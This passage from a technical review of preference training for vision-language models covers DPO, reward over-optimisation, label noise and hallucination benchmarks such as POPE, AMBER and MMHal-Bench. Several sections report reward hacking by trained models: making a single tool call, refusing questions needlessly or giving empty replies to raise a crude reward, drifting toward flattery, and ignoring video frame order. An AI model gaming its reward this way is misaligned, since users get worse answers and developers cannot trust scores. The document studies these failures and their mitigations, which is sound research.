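One set of scores used earlier to compare pairing rules, 2.0, 1.1, 0.9 and −0.5, gives advantages of about 1.26, 0.25, 0.03 and −1.54. The other set, 1.3, 1.2, 1.2 and 1.1, gives about 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Dividing by the standard deviation makes a gap of 0.2 between the highest and lowest scores affect the policy about as much as a gap of 2.5, although the smaller gap may be mostly scoring error.

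Scoring at every step amplifies the scorer's mistakes the most. If the scorer overrates a phrase, the policy writes it more often and gets rewarded for it more often, so the phrase can spread through all the answers within one training run.

### What open models use

*Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes three stages after pretraining: tuning on worked examples, distillation (in which smaller models learn from a larger one), and reinforcement learning. None of them trains on preference pairs. During reinforcement learning, programs check the answers to questions with a definite solution, such as maths problems. For open-ended questions, a judge model compares each answer with a reference answer. Reward models are used only to filter the worked examples before the first stage. A mistake there can let a poor example through, but the policy isn't trained to maximise the reward model's score,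 so it doesn't learn to exploit the mistake.

The Qwen team still encountered reward hacking. When they trained a model to use image tools, it began to make only one tool call whatever the task required, because one call was enough to earn the rewards for a correct answer and sound reasoning. They added a reward for making about as many calls as the task seemed to need. Another Qwen model estimated that number, so the added reward is also a proxy.

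*InternVL3.5* first trains the policy on about 200,000 existing pairs with a loss that includes DPO, then uses online reinforcement learning on about 70,000 questions. Most of these questions come from the same source as the pairs, and the team kept those for which 20% to 80% of earlier answers were correct. The report argues that the first stage reduces reward hacking because the answers are collected separately from the updates. This stage also takes little compute, since several models can share one set of answers. *Intern-S1* (2025), a report on a scientific model, describes online reinforcement learning on more than 1,000 tasks at once, with a mix of rewards that varies by task.

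Some recent open models still train on a fixed set of labelled pairs. InternVL3.5 does this as a preparatory stage, while smaller projects such as AMALIA-VL use it as a main method. When the largest models use reinforcement learning, much of their reward comes from answer keys and references, which are harder to exploit than a reward model's scores.

### Random and systematic label errors

Suppose one answer is truly better than another, but a fraction $e$ of the labels on pairs like this are flipped at random. If $m$ is the DPO margin in favour of the better answer, the average loss is

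$$-(1-e)\log\sigma(m) - e\log\sigma(-m)$$

It is lowest where $\sigma(m) = 1-e$, which gives $m = \log\frac{1-e}{e}$. The margin is $\beta$ times the difference between the two log-ratios, so the ideal difference is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1-e}{e}$$

With $\beta$ at 0.1, the values are:

| Labels flipped | Ideal margin | Ideal difference in log-ratios |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.20 | 22.0 |
| 20% | 1.39 | 13.9 |
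| 30% | 0.85 | 8.5 |
| 40% | 0.41 | 4.1 |

Randomly flipped labels weaken the policy's preference for the better answer, but don't reverse it as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. More data also helps, because the flips cancel out over many similar pairs. Without flips, the loss keeps falling as the log-ratios move apart, so there is no ideal margin, and a little noise can limit this separation.

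The calculation assumes that the policy learns from many similar pairs together. In practice, each pair usually appears with only one label, and a large network trained on the same data many times can memorise the flipped labels.

Systematic errors do more harm than random ones. Suppose a fifth of the pairs have questions that assume an absent object, and a scorer always picks the confident wrong answer on these but labels every other pair correctly. Its accuracy is 80%, the same as that of a scorer that flips 20% of labels at random, so a benchmark that reports only accuracy would rate the two equally. But DPO on the first scorer's labels would train the policy to accept false assumptions, with no upper limit on the margin by which it prefers the wrong answer, and more data of the same kind would reinforce this.

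In an extreme case, one VLFeedback experiment always marked GPT-4V's answer as chosen. The labels were perfectly consistent, but training on them made the policy worse at MME's perception questions.

### How selection favours scoring errors

Even a scorer with purely random errors gives a biased picture of the answers it picks. Suppose the true quality of four candidate answers varies with a variance of 1, and the scorer adds an independent error that also has a variance of 1. Both follow the normal (bell-shaped) distribution and average zero. The scores then have a variance of 2, or a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of four draws from a normal distribution lies 1.03 standard deviations above the mean on average, so the top score averages

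$$1.03 \times 1.41 \approx 1.46$$

Quality and error contribute equally to the variance, so on average half of the top score of 1.46, or 0.73, is real quality and the rest is error. A perfect scorer would have picked an answer with an average quality of 1.03. Similarly, the rejected answer scores −1.46 but has an average quality of −0.73. The pair's label is still right more often than not, but the pair's score gap of 2.91 is twice the average difference in quality.

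Developers can detect this inflation by rescoring the chosen answers with a second scorer. If the two scorers' errors are unrelated, the new scores will average 0.73.

This kind of selection is wasteful but not harmful. With 16 candidates, the top-scoring answer has a score of about 2.50 and a real quality of 1.25. Stronger selection by score still gives better answers, because large scoring errors are no more common than large differences in quality.

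Rare but large errors change this. Suppose one answer in a hundred contains a trick that the scorer overrates so much that the answer always wins. The chance that at least one candidate contains the trick is 3.9% among four candidates, 47% among 64 and 99% among 500. An error that hardly affects a dataset built from groups of four can therefore dominate once a policy has sampled thousands of answers.

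Averaging several scorers reduces both kinds of error if they make different mistakes. With three scorers whose errors are independent, the quality of the top answer out of four rises from 0.73 to 0.89. If half of the error variance is common to all three, it rises only to 0.80. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested such ensembles on text models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, and found that cautious ways of combining the scores, such as taking the lowest, protected well against over-optimisation. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), however, found that reward models often shared errors, especially when they came from the same pretrained network, and that the policy exploited those shared errors. Three vision-language reward models trained on VLFeedback would probably have the same weakness.

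### Over-optimisation in text models

Over-optimisation means training past the point where performance on the real goal stops improving. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, connect it to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Early in training, answers with a high reward are usually good. Later, the policy produces kinds of answers that were rare in the reward model's training data, and the reward model scores these mostly on surface features.

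The classic measurements come from text models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton needed to measure the true quality of more answers than people could judge, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models on pairs labelled by the gold model, then trained the policy against the proxies. The proxy score kept rising with more training, but the gold score rose and then fell.

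They measured the distance that the policy had moved from its starting point as $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. Two simple formulas fitted the gold score, one for picking the best of $n$ answers and one for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constant $a$ describes how quickly quality improves at first, and $b$ describes how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. Both depend on the reward model. When the reward model was larger or trained on more data, quality improved more before it declined.

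With invented, illustrative values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$ in the best-of-$n$ formula, quality peaks at $d = 2$ and returns to its starting level at $d = 4$. Picking the best of $n$ answers produces a KL divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so quality would peak at about 148 candidates. Picking the best of four gives a divergence of 0.64 and $d = 0.80$, well within the range where more selection helps.

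#### Limiting the drift

The standard protection is a penalty on the KL divergence from the reference model, and its strength, $\beta$, matters a great deal. The ideal policy weights each of the reference model's answers by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward. Suppose 1% of those answers contain a trick that earns 0.5 points too many, and all the answers are otherwise equal. At $\beta = 0.1$, the trick makes an answer $e^5 \approx 148$ times as likely relative to the others, and it appears in 60% of the ideal policy's answers. At $\beta = 0.5$, the factor is 2.7 and the share is 2.7%.

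The penalty applies equally to deserved and undeserved points, so it slows real improvement by the same factor as over-optimisation. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it worked much like stopping early. A policy trained with the penalty reached a higher proxy score at a given distance from the starting policy, but its gold score at that distance was no better.

#### Over-optimisation without a reward model

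DPO can over-optimise even though it doesn't use a reward model during training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods on text models. Quality again rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model. When the limit on this movement was loose, the decline often began before the end of the first pass through the data.

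This can happen because the DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios and does not score answers outside the pairs. Suppose the chosen answer's log-ratio is −10 and the rejected answer's is −20. The policy has then become about 22,000 times less likely to write the chosen answer. At $\beta = 0.1$ the margin is still 1 and the loss 0.31, the same as if the log-ratios were +10 and 0. The probability taken from both answers has gone to unlabelled answers, which may be worse than either.

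*InternVL3.5* adds two losses to DPO that can counteract this. The first treats the quality of each answer separately, and the second is the ordinary loss for learning to write an example answer. A developer using plain DPO can raise $\beta$, or stop training when results on a trusted test begin to fall. The training loss can keep falling after quality has peaked, so it doesn't show when to stop.

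#### Relabelling fresh answers

Generating new pairs with the latest policy partly solves the problem, because the reward model then labels the answers that the policy has become more likely to give. If training on old pairs has made the policy prone to a new fault, some of the new candidates will show it, and a good reward model will give them lower scores.

A scorer that misses the fault will make it more common. Suppose 10% of the policy's answers flatter the user, and each round of training doubles the odds of flattery because the scorer scores flattering answers higher. Over four rounds, the share grows to 18%, 31%, 47% and 64%. If each round also uses the latest policy as its reference model, the drift penalty limits how far the policy moves in that round but not how far it moves in total.

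Zou, Hong and colleagues (2026) also update the scorer in *Beyond Reward Scoring*. Two copies of the same vision-language model, a generator and a critic, discuss which answer in a human-labelled pair is better. The generator may write an improved answer only if both chose the one people preferred. The critic then compares the new answer with the preferred one. The human labels keep correcting the critic during training, but they don't cover its verdict on the new answer. The average score across eight tests rose by 2.4 points for the models with 2 billion and 4 billion parameters, and by 3.5 points for the model with 8 billion. GRPO and DPO did better than this method at 2 billion parameters.

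### Giving the reward model captions

To help LLaVA-RLHF's reward model catch the hallucinations it missed, Sun and colleagues gave it information the policy didn't have, such as human-written captions or the correct option for a multiple-choice question. The reward model received this information with the image and question when it scored an answer. They called this factually augmented reinforcement learning.

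If a caption says that a motorcycle is parked with nobody on it, even a reward model that is poor at reading images can easily reject "the rider is a woman". The caption doesn't help with details it leaves out. Synth-Align could have used the same idea by showing ArmoRM a description of each image. The image prompt would be the easiest description to supply, but ArmoRM would then mark down answers that correctly reported where Stable Diffusion had departed from the prompt. Captions written from the finished image would avoid this problem.

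*RoVRM* provides a related test, though its captions replace the images during part of the reward model's training and don't accompany them at scoring time. The reward model first learns from pairs of text answers, then from visual pairs with captions in place of the images, and finally from pairs with the images themselves. The researchers used it in two ways on LLaVA-1.5-7B, to pick the best of eight answers and to train the policy by reinforcement learning. They then removed one part of its training at a time and measured the share of responses with hallucinations on AMBER:

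| Reward model | Best of eight | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Complete training | 23.9% | 23.4% |
| Without the text-answer stage | 26.7% | 35.0% |
| Without the caption stage | 24.9% | 28.2% |
| Without selecting which pairs to train on | 25.1% | 32.2% |

The caption stage made a difference of 1.0 point for selection and 4.8 points for reinforcement learning. The other two changes show the same pattern, with reinforcement learning losing four to seven times as much as selection. This is good evidence that a flaw in the scorer can matter little when it labels answers but a great deal when a policy trains against it. A reward model trained only on text preferences did worse, particularly in reinforcement learning. ArmoRM has never been trained on images either, so it is safer to use for labels than as an online reward.

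Optimising harder against the complete reward model also made answers mention slightly fewer of the objects in an image. Picking the best of eight answers raised the share of objects mentioned from 50.3% to 53.2%, but reinforcement learning with the same reward model lowered it to 48.2%. The researchers suspect that preference training slightly weakens a model's ability to follow instructions. Another possible cause is that the visual pairs came from RLAIF-V, whose labels penalise false claims but not omissions, so a model can score well by saying less.

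### An experiment on reward hacking

The clearest evidence of reward hacking in vision-language models comes from *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (July 2026). Yao, Wang and colleagues trained four sizes of Qwen3-VL with deliberately imperfect rewards. The models had to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. Each model first learned from worked examples, then trained with GRPO on 649 questions, writing eight answers to each.

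They compared three rewards:

- The outcome-only reward used the question's risk label and whether the response contained a phrase such as "I cannot". Refusing a risky question earned 3 points and answering it lost 3. Answering a harmless question earned 1.5 and refusing it lost 1.5.
- The answer-aware reward gave less weight to refusals and added up to 3 points for using the same words as a reference answer.
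- The evidence-aware reward also gave points for mentioning things on a list of the image's contents, and took points away for words found in neither the list nor the reference answer.

The outcome-only reward favours refusal when the policy is unsure whether a question is risky. If the chance that it is risky is $p$, refusing scores $4.5p - 1.5$ on average and answering scores $1.5 - 4.5p$, so refusing scores higher whenever $p$ is above one third. In the training set, 36% of the questions were risky, so a policy that couldn't tell risky questions from harmless ones would have scored best by refusing everything. The reward also subtracted 0.01 points per word and didn't depend on an answer's content, so a brief, empty reply to a harmless question scored higher than a full one.

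A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, then judged the answers to 320 new questions. It counted a response as hacking if, for example, it refused without need or gave a generic reply that ignored the question. The share of hacking responses was:

| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| Answer-aware | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| Evidence-aware, by keyword | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

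Larger models hacked less, and so did models trained with the answer-aware reward. Size alone did not prevent hacking. With the outcome-only reward, the judge rated 54.9% of the 32B model's responses worse than the ones the model gave before reinforcement learning. The answer-aware reward cut this to 26.4%, and the average response improved slightly.

Some of the hacking could have been present before reinforcement learning, so Yao and colleagues looked separately at the responses whose reward had gone up. In several settings, hacking was more common among these than among all responses, so the gains in reward went disproportionately to bad answers. All the models were trained with a KL penalty of 0.04, which evidently didn't prevent this.

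The keyword check made results worse at all four sizes, probably because a policy can name objects from the image without using them to answer the question. Each increase is small, at 7 to 11 of the 320 questions, and would not be convincing on its own. But all four are in the same direction, and nothing suggests that the check helped.

A judge model did better as a source of visual evidence. On questions about charts, adding its verdict to the reward lowered the rate of reward hacking from 10.0% to 8.5%. But this was a different task, and the same model was used as the judge in training and to measure the hacking, so the policy may have partly learned to produce answers that this model scores well.

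The choice of algorithm also affected the rate of reward hacking. In a stress test, one exact sentence of refusal earned 5 points and most other responses lost 1. GRPO ended with hacking rates of 48% to 53%, compared with 67% to 68% for RLOO. DAPO's rate fell from 67.2% at 2B to 45.5% at 8B. Yao and colleagues suggest that GRPO reduces the effect of extreme rewards by dividing by the standard deviation. The same division magnifies tiny score differences, so it helps when scoring errors are large but hurts when they are small.

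By a rough count, each model in Yao and colleagues' main experiment had about 26,000 answers scored over five passes through the data, fewer than the 36,000 that ArmoRM scored for Synth-Align. But their models received repeated feedback and so could adapt to the reward, unlike the models that wrote Synth-Align's answers.

The exact rates don't carry over to other kinds of training. The rewards were simple rules, one of them built to be exploited, whereas a trained reward model has less obvious faults. The policies and the final judge all belonged to one model family, and there was no large-scale human check. The experiment only used reinforcement learning, so it doesn't measure how much reward hacking DPO would produce on a fixed set of pairs.

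### DPO and reinforcement learning on the same data

Zou and colleagues come closer to that comparison. As baselines for their own method, they trained Qwen3-VL on the same 39,369 human-labelled pairs with DPO and with two reinforcement learning methods, GRPO and the older proximal policy optimisation (PPO). About three-quarters of the pairs concerned helpfulness and the rest safety.

GRPO raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score on MM-SafetyBench, a test of resistance to harmful requests, from 57.2 to 74.7. But its score for giving effective answers on SIUO, another safety test, fell from 92.2 to 24.0. Zou and colleagues suspect that the policy had over-optimised the safety signal and refused too broadly. DPO lowered the effectiveness score only to 83.2 and PPO to 88.0, but both raised the MM-SafetyBench score only to about 61.

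How far a policy moves probably matters more for over-optimisation than whether it is trained with reinforcement learning or DPO, and the distance depends on the settings and the starting model as well as the method. PPO also scores answers during training, but it did less damage than DPO here. With the 2-billion-parameter model, all three methods lowered the effectiveness score by similar amounts, from 49.7 to between 23 and 28.

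Despite the collapse, GRPO's average across the eight main scores for the 4-billion-parameter model fell by only 0.4 points, because gains elsewhere offset the losses and the average excluded SIUO's separate effectiveness score. A test used to decide when to stop training has to measure the qualities that optimising the reward might worsen, and report them separately.

### How quickly a shortcut can form

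Such a test also has to run often. In *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, Xu (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model to answer multiple-choice questions about videos, with a reward for correct answers. Xu periodically shuffled the frames of test videos and counted how many answers stayed the same. The share held at 75% to 78% until about step 16, then jumped to 91% by about step 24. A second run with a different random seed gave nearly the same curve. The starting figure suggests that many of the questions didn't depend on frame order, but the jump shows that the policy came to rely on frame order even less during training.

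Xu then added a penalty for correct answers that didn't change when the frames were shuffled. Starting the penalty before the jump brought the share down to 60% within 50 steps. Starting it after the jump left the share between 78% and 88% over 50 steps.

The penalty can make a wrong answer earn more than a correct one. A correct answer in the right format earned 1 point and a wrong one 0.1, but the penalty took 1 or 2 points from a correct answer that survived the shuffling. Accuracy fell from 82% without the penalty to 61% with the 1-point penalty and 55% with the 2-point penalty. Xu interprets the fall as the loss of accuracy that had come from guessing, but some of it may have come from the policy learning to give wrong answers to avoid the penalty.

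The results come from one model and one kind of penalty, so the timing will differ with other models and penalties. In these runs, a developer who first tested the policy at step 50 would have found that it had already learned the shortcut.

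## Does the data make models more factual?

Most claims that preference training makes a vision-language model more factual are based on four tests: POPE, Object HalBench, AMBER and MMHal-Bench. These tests measure different things, so a model can improve on one while getting worse on another. Synth-Align's results include several such cases.

### What the tests measure

POPE asks yes/no questions about whether an object is in a photograph, and the correct answer is yes for half of them. Some of the objects that aren't there are common in photographs generally, or usually appear alongside the things in this one, so a model that relies on what is typical will say yes too often. Every question has a known answer, so scoring doesn't require a judge model. But POPE only tests whether objects are present, so a model with a perfect score could still invent colours, numbers and actions when it writes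 a description.

Object HalBench tests descriptions using the CHAIR measures. *RLHF-V* (2023) uses ChatGPT to extract the objects that a description mentions. CHAIR-s is the share of descriptions with at least one false object, among those that mention any object from COCO's list. CHAIR-i is the share of all object mentions that are false. If one description correctly names four objects and another names six, one of them absent from the image, CHAIR-s is 50% and CHAIR-i is 10%. Neither measure penalizes omissions or invented objects outside COCO's categories, such as a lamp post. CHAIR-s also tends to rise with length because a longer description has more chances to include a false object.

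AMBER has one part for descriptions and one for yes/no questions. The description part uses 1,004 images, according to *ReWEIGH the Evidence* (2026). Results for this part include a CHAIR score per mention and coverage, the share of an image's listed objects that the description includes. Coverage shows when a model has avoided errors by saying less. The yes/no part covers existence, attributes, relations, states, numbers and actions, according to *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025).

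MMHal-Bench is much smaller, with 96 questions, 12 in each of eight categories such as counting and comparison. Sun and colleagues created it and used GPT-4 as the grader. GPT-4 receives a list of the objects in the image, the question, a human answer and the model's response, but not the image. It scores the response from 0 to 6, and a score below 3 means the response contains a hallucination. A single question changes the hallucination rate by about one percentage point.

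A grader that can't see the image makes mistakes. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024) reports a manual check that disagreed with the MMHal-Bench score in about 20% of cases. Some responses with hallucinations passed, and some valid ones failed. In a check by Yu and colleagues, people agreed with 85 of 100 comparisons based on the scores.

Researchers also use different graders. *CHASD* (2026) uses GPT-4o, while *ReWEIGH the Evidence* uses a small version of GPT-4.1. The hallucination rate for the untrained LLaVA-1.5-7B is 51.0% in Wijaya and colleagues' paper and 63.5% in Yu and colleagues' paper, a difference of 12 questions out of 96. A score from one paper is therefore a poor baseline for a result in another.

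### Synth-Align's results on LLaVA-1.5

Wijaya and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on about 9,000 pairs and report these results:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | 51.0% | 25.0% |
| MMHal-Bench score, out of 6 | 2.36 | 3.49 |
| AMBER CHAIR | 7.7% | 7.5% |
| AMBER coverage | 51.6% | 49.7% |
| POPE accuracy | 86.1% | 87.6% |
| POPE precision | 89.1% | 97.8% |

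The fall on MMHal-Bench, from 49 questions to 24, is too large to be chance. Even if we treat the two sets of responses as answers to different questions, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 13 to 39 percentage points. Random grading errors can't explain the fall either, because they pull both rates towards 50% and make a real difference look smaller.

A systematic preference in the grader could explain part of it. ArmoRM, the reward model that chose the winning answers in Synth-Align, doesn't take images as input, and 41% of the ratings it was trained on came from GPT-4. A policy trained on its labels may have learned to write the kind of answer that GPT-4 rates highly. The grader also receives a human reference answer, which limits this effect but doesn't remove it, because the reference can't cover every claim in a long response.

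The AMBER results give little support for a large improvement, since the share of false object mentions (CHAIR) fell by only 0.2 points and descriptions covered slightly less of each image. The other preference-trained models that Wijaya and colleagues list under LLaVA-1.5 have CHAIR scores between 3.0% and 7.4%, all lower than Synth-Align's 7.5%. That comparison is loose because the MMHal-Bench scores listed for Silkie and RLHF-V match those that Yu and colleagues give for models with 10 and 13 billion parameters.

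Both results could be right, because MMHal-Bench tests answers to direct questions about counts and relations as well as objects, while AMBER's CHAIR score covers only objects in descriptions. Synth-Align may have improved answers to direct questions without making descriptions more accurate. The training did not damage general ability. Accuracy rose from 66.8% to 69.0% on ScienceQA, a set of science questions, and from 50.0% to 55.3% on VizWiz, which contains questions that blind people asked about their own photographs.

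### Why POPE precision rose

POPE precision, the share of "yes" answers that are correct, rose from 89.1% to 97.8%. That looks much more impressive than the 1.5-point gain in accuracy. Because the test is balanced, we can work out why the two gains differ.

Let $R$ be recall, the share of present objects to which the model says yes, and $F$ the share of absent objects to which it says yes. With equal numbers of both kinds of question, accuracy $A$ and precision $P$ are

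$$A = \frac{R + (1 - F)}{2} \qquad\qquad P = \frac{R}{R + F}$$

Eliminating $F$ gives

$$R = \frac{P\,(2A - 1)}{2P - 1}$$

Before training, recall was 0.891 × 0.722 / 0.782, or about 82%. After training, it was 0.978 × 0.752 / 0.956, or about 77%. For every 1,000 questions, that means:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" to one of 500 present objects | 411 | 385 |
| "Yes" to one of 500 absent objects | 50 | 9 |
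| Wrong answers in total | 139 | 124 |

The policy avoided 41 false alarms but missed 26 more objects that were there. Much of the gain in precision therefore came with a drop in "yes" answers. Of the 67 "yes" answers it gave up, 41 were wrong, compared with 50 of the original 461, so the drop wasn't random. But a stricter threshold for answering "yes" would also remove the most doubtful answers first. Separating better perception from a stricter threshold would require the probabilities behind the answers, which Wijaya and colleagues don't report.

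Their results for datasets of different sizes suggest that caution came first. The recall figures below come from the same formula, and the untrained model's accuracy is 0.2 points lower here than in their main results:

| Pairs | POPE accuracy | POPE precision | POPE recall | CHAIR-s | CHAIR-i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.9% | 89.1% | 82% | 66.8% | 12.7% |
| 2,000 | 82.1% | 96.8% | 66% | 47.3% | 35.9% |
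| 5,000 | 84.8% | 97.9% | 71% | 43.7% | 28.0% |
| 7,000 | 87.5% | 97.0% | 77% | 42.4% | 26.7% |
| 9,000 | 87.6% | 97.8% | 77% | 40.7% | 24.8% |
| 12,000 | 88.1% | 97.5% | 78% | 39.0% | 23.6% |

Training on 2,000 pairs produced nearly all of the gain in precision, but the trained model missed a third of the objects in the photographs, and its POPE accuracy was below the untrained model's. Larger sets mostly brought recall back up. Wijaya and colleagues take the series as evidence that more data improves performance. That is true among the trained models, but it took somewhere between 5,000 and 7,000 pairs for accuracy to exceed the untrained model's.

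### Two results that need explaining

The last two columns of that table appear to contradict each other. With 9,000 pairs, fewer descriptions contained a false object (CHAIR-s fell from 66.8% to 40.7%), yet the share of object mentions that were false nearly doubled (CHAIR-i rose from 12.7% to 24.8%). Wijaya and colleagues don't comment on this.

It is possible in principle. Suppose nearly every description mentions some object from the list, with $m$ mentions on average, and each faulty description contains $k$ false ones. Then

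$$\text{CHAIR-i} = \frac{k \times \text{CHAIR-s}}{m} \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{m}{k} = \frac{\text{CHAIR-s}}{\text{CHAIR-i}}$$

The ratio falls from 5.3 before training to 1.6 after it. If faulty descriptions still contained as many false objects each, the descriptions would have to mention less than a third as many objects as before, which is hard to reconcile with the drop of only two points in coverage on AMBER. If the descriptions mentioned as many objects as before, each faulty description would have to contain more than three times as many false objects.

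A more likely explanation is that the comparison mixes figures from different versions of the test. The ratio is between 1.3 and 1.7 for every model trained on Synth-Align and for the untrained LLaVA-1.6, but between 3.3 and 5.8 for all the other models, including the untrained LLaVA-1.5. Yu and colleagues report 54.5% and 27.8% for the untrained LLaVA-1.5, a ratio of 2.0, which is much closer to the Synth-Align group.

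Against that baseline, training on the 9,000 pairs lowers both rates, from 54.5% to 40.7% and from 27.8% to 24.8%. Using this baseline removes the contradiction, but also about half of the improvement in CHAIR-s. This is an inference from the numbers, which Wijaya and colleagues could check by running the untrained model through their own test.

The results for LLaVA-1.6-7B, a newer version of the same model, are also puzzling. Training on 9,000 pairs made its hallucinations worse. CHAIR-s rose from 11.7% to 14.0% and CHAIR-i from 6.8% to 8.5%, while POPE accuracy fell from 86.5% to 84.9%. Training on 12,000 pairs made it slightly better than the original model, with a CHAIR-s of 10.0%, a CHAIR-i of 5.9% and a POPE accuracy of 86.6%.

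An extra 3,000 pairs of the same kind would not normally turn a harmful effect into a beneficial one. If the test used 300 descriptions, the standard error of a rate near 12% would be about two points, so both CHAIR-s changes could be due to chance. The safest conclusion is that Synth-Align had no clear effect on LLaVA-1.6.

This may be because LLaVA-1.6 had little to learn from the answers. Wijaya and colleagues list five models as sources of answers, and three of them are LLaVA-1.6 models. On POPE, the untrained LLaVA-1.6-7B has a precision of 95.7% and a recall of about 76%, and training brought LLaVA-1.5 to almost the same scores. The data may have taught LLaVA-1.5 to answer like LLaVA-1.6, in which case a base model that already answers that way would gain little.

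### RLAIF-V's results

RLAIF-V reduced false objects in LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions far more than Synth-Align did. The model being trained writes all the answers, and the labels come from a model that checks each claim against the image. Yu and colleagues report that, on Object HalBench, four rounds of training cut the share of descriptions with a hallucination from 54.5% to 10.5% and the share of object mentions that were false from 27.8% to 5.2%.

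These conditions suit the method. Some of the training images came from COCO, and the description prompts used in training came from the RLHF-V project, which also shaped the version of Object HalBench that Yu and colleagues used.

The improvement was smaller in human evaluation. People checked responses to 146 prompts, 50 from Object HalBench and 96 from MMHal-Bench. They found hallucinations in 98 responses before training and 65 (45%) after, a relative reduction of 33.7%. People can notice wrong colours and invented actions, not just objects that aren't in the image, so their count is a better guide to factuality in general.

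The improvement in descriptions carries over to AMBER. In the figures Wijaya and colleagues list for RLAIF-V, CHAIR falls from 7.7% to 3.0%, while coverage falls only from 51.6% to 50.4%. The policy therefore removed more than half of its false mentions without describing much less. Together, these figures are much better evidence than a fall in CHAIR-s alone, which shorter descriptions could produce.

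On POPE, however, RLAIF-V scores 81.6% accuracy and 94.6% precision in the same comparison. Its recall works out at 67%, compared with 82% for the untrained model. Because RLAIF-V's labels don't penalise omissions, a policy trained on them has an incentive to answer no when it is unsure. On AMBER's yes/no questions, by contrast, accuracy rose from 73.5% to 76.8% in Yu and colleagues' own tests. Those questions also cover attributes and relations, so greater caution about whether an object exists may matter less there.

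OmniLMM, the 12-billion-parameter model that labelled its own answers, improved as well. Its hallucination rate on Object HalBench fell from 19.4% to 4.5%, and people found hallucinations in 52 of its 146 responses, down from 77. On MMHal-Bench, the number of questions it answered with hallucinations fell only from 35 to 31. No stronger model took part in the labelling, so OmniLMM can't have improved simply by copying a better one.

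### Borrowed answers and human labels

The results so far compare a model before and after training, but finding out which feature of the data matters requires changing one feature at a time. Yu and colleagues ran two experiments of this kind on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The first used the same questions for every dataset, taken from RLHF-V, a set in which people corrected mistakes in models' answers. The second used the same number of pairs in each dataset.

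| Experiment | Training pairs | Object HalBench, descriptions | Object HalBench, mentions | AMBER yes/no accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| | No preference training | 54.5% | 27.8% | 73.5% |
| Same questions | RLHF-V's human-corrected pairs | 28.5% | 12.3% | 76.4% |
| Same questions | Policy's own answers, model labels | 10.1% | 4.7% | 80.1% |
| Same questions | As above, but human-written chosen answers | 25.7% | 11.8% | 73.3% |
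| Same size | VLFeedback, GPT-4V labels | 37.9% | 21.0% | 72.8% |
| Same size | Policy's own answers, claim-by-claim labels | 20.6% | 10.4% | 80.5% |
| Same size | Policy's own answers, one overall score each | 53.1% | 26.2% | 73.5% |

Replacing the policy's own chosen answers with human-written ones raised the hallucination rate from 10.1% to 25.7%, although Yu and colleagues say the human answers were higher quality. They suspect that the policy learned superficial differences between human and model prose. The reward model that scored below chance had the same problem, because it had learned to tell human captions from model captions.

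The comparison with VLFeedback also favours training on the policy's own answers. People agreed with 92.3% of VLFeedback's labels and 96.7% of RLAIF-V's, but the hallucination rates on Object HalBench differed much more, at 37.9% and 20.6%. With OmniLMM as the labeller for RLAIF-V, agreement fell to 90.0%, below VLFeedback's, but the hallucination rate was 33.0%, still lower than VLFeedback's. The agreement figures probably come from small samples, and the datasets also differ in their questions. Even so, it seems to matter a good deal that VLFeedback's answers came from a pool of other models.

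These experiments don't show that model labels are better than human labels. RLHF-V's pairs did worse than RLAIF-V's, but its annotators corrected answers from a few other models. Yu and colleagues point out that those models hallucinate differently from LLaVA-1.5, which makes the corrections less useful for training it. A fair test would have people and a reward model label the same pairs of answers, then train one policy on each set of labels. None of the studies described here has done this and measured hallucination.

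Zou and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on newer base models. After DPO on their human-labelled pairs, Qwen3-VL's MM-Vet score rose by 3.1 points for the 2-billion-parameter model and 1.0 point for the 4-billion model, but fell by 4.9 points for the 8-billion model. PPO on the same data, using a scalar reward, raised the scores by 1.7, 0.6 and 0.2 points, respectively.

Zou and colleagues didn't use a hallucination test, so they can't show whether human labels make a model more factual. They show only that human labels don't reliably improve a capable model's answers about images. DPO and PPO also differ in many ways besides the source of their labels, so comparing them doesn't test human labels against reward-model labels.

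### A control with random labels

Any of these improvements could come partly from training itself rather than from the labels. Li, Fan and colleagues (October 2026) tested this by including a dataset whose labels carried no information.

The policy was Qwen3-VL-2B, and it wrote all the answers itself. There were 500 prompts for each of four tasks, two of them captioning tasks and two sets of exam and maths questions. The researchers then built three datasets:

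- In the scorer-picked set of 2,000 pairs, a linear reward model built on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL chose the best and worst answers.
- In the verified set of 3,462 pairs, automatic checks against object lists and answer keys separated correct answers from incorrect ones.
- In the random set of 1,999 pairs, both answers and the label were chosen at random.

They trained a copy of the policy on each set with one round of DPO, making two passes through the data, and had each copy describe 500 COCO photographs:

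| Training pairs | CHAIR-s | CHAIR-i | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6% | 8.3% | 245 |
| Scorer-picked | 39.0% | 7.9% | 228 |
| Verified | 41.4% | 7.3% | 242 |
| Random | 41.2% | 8.2% | 245 |

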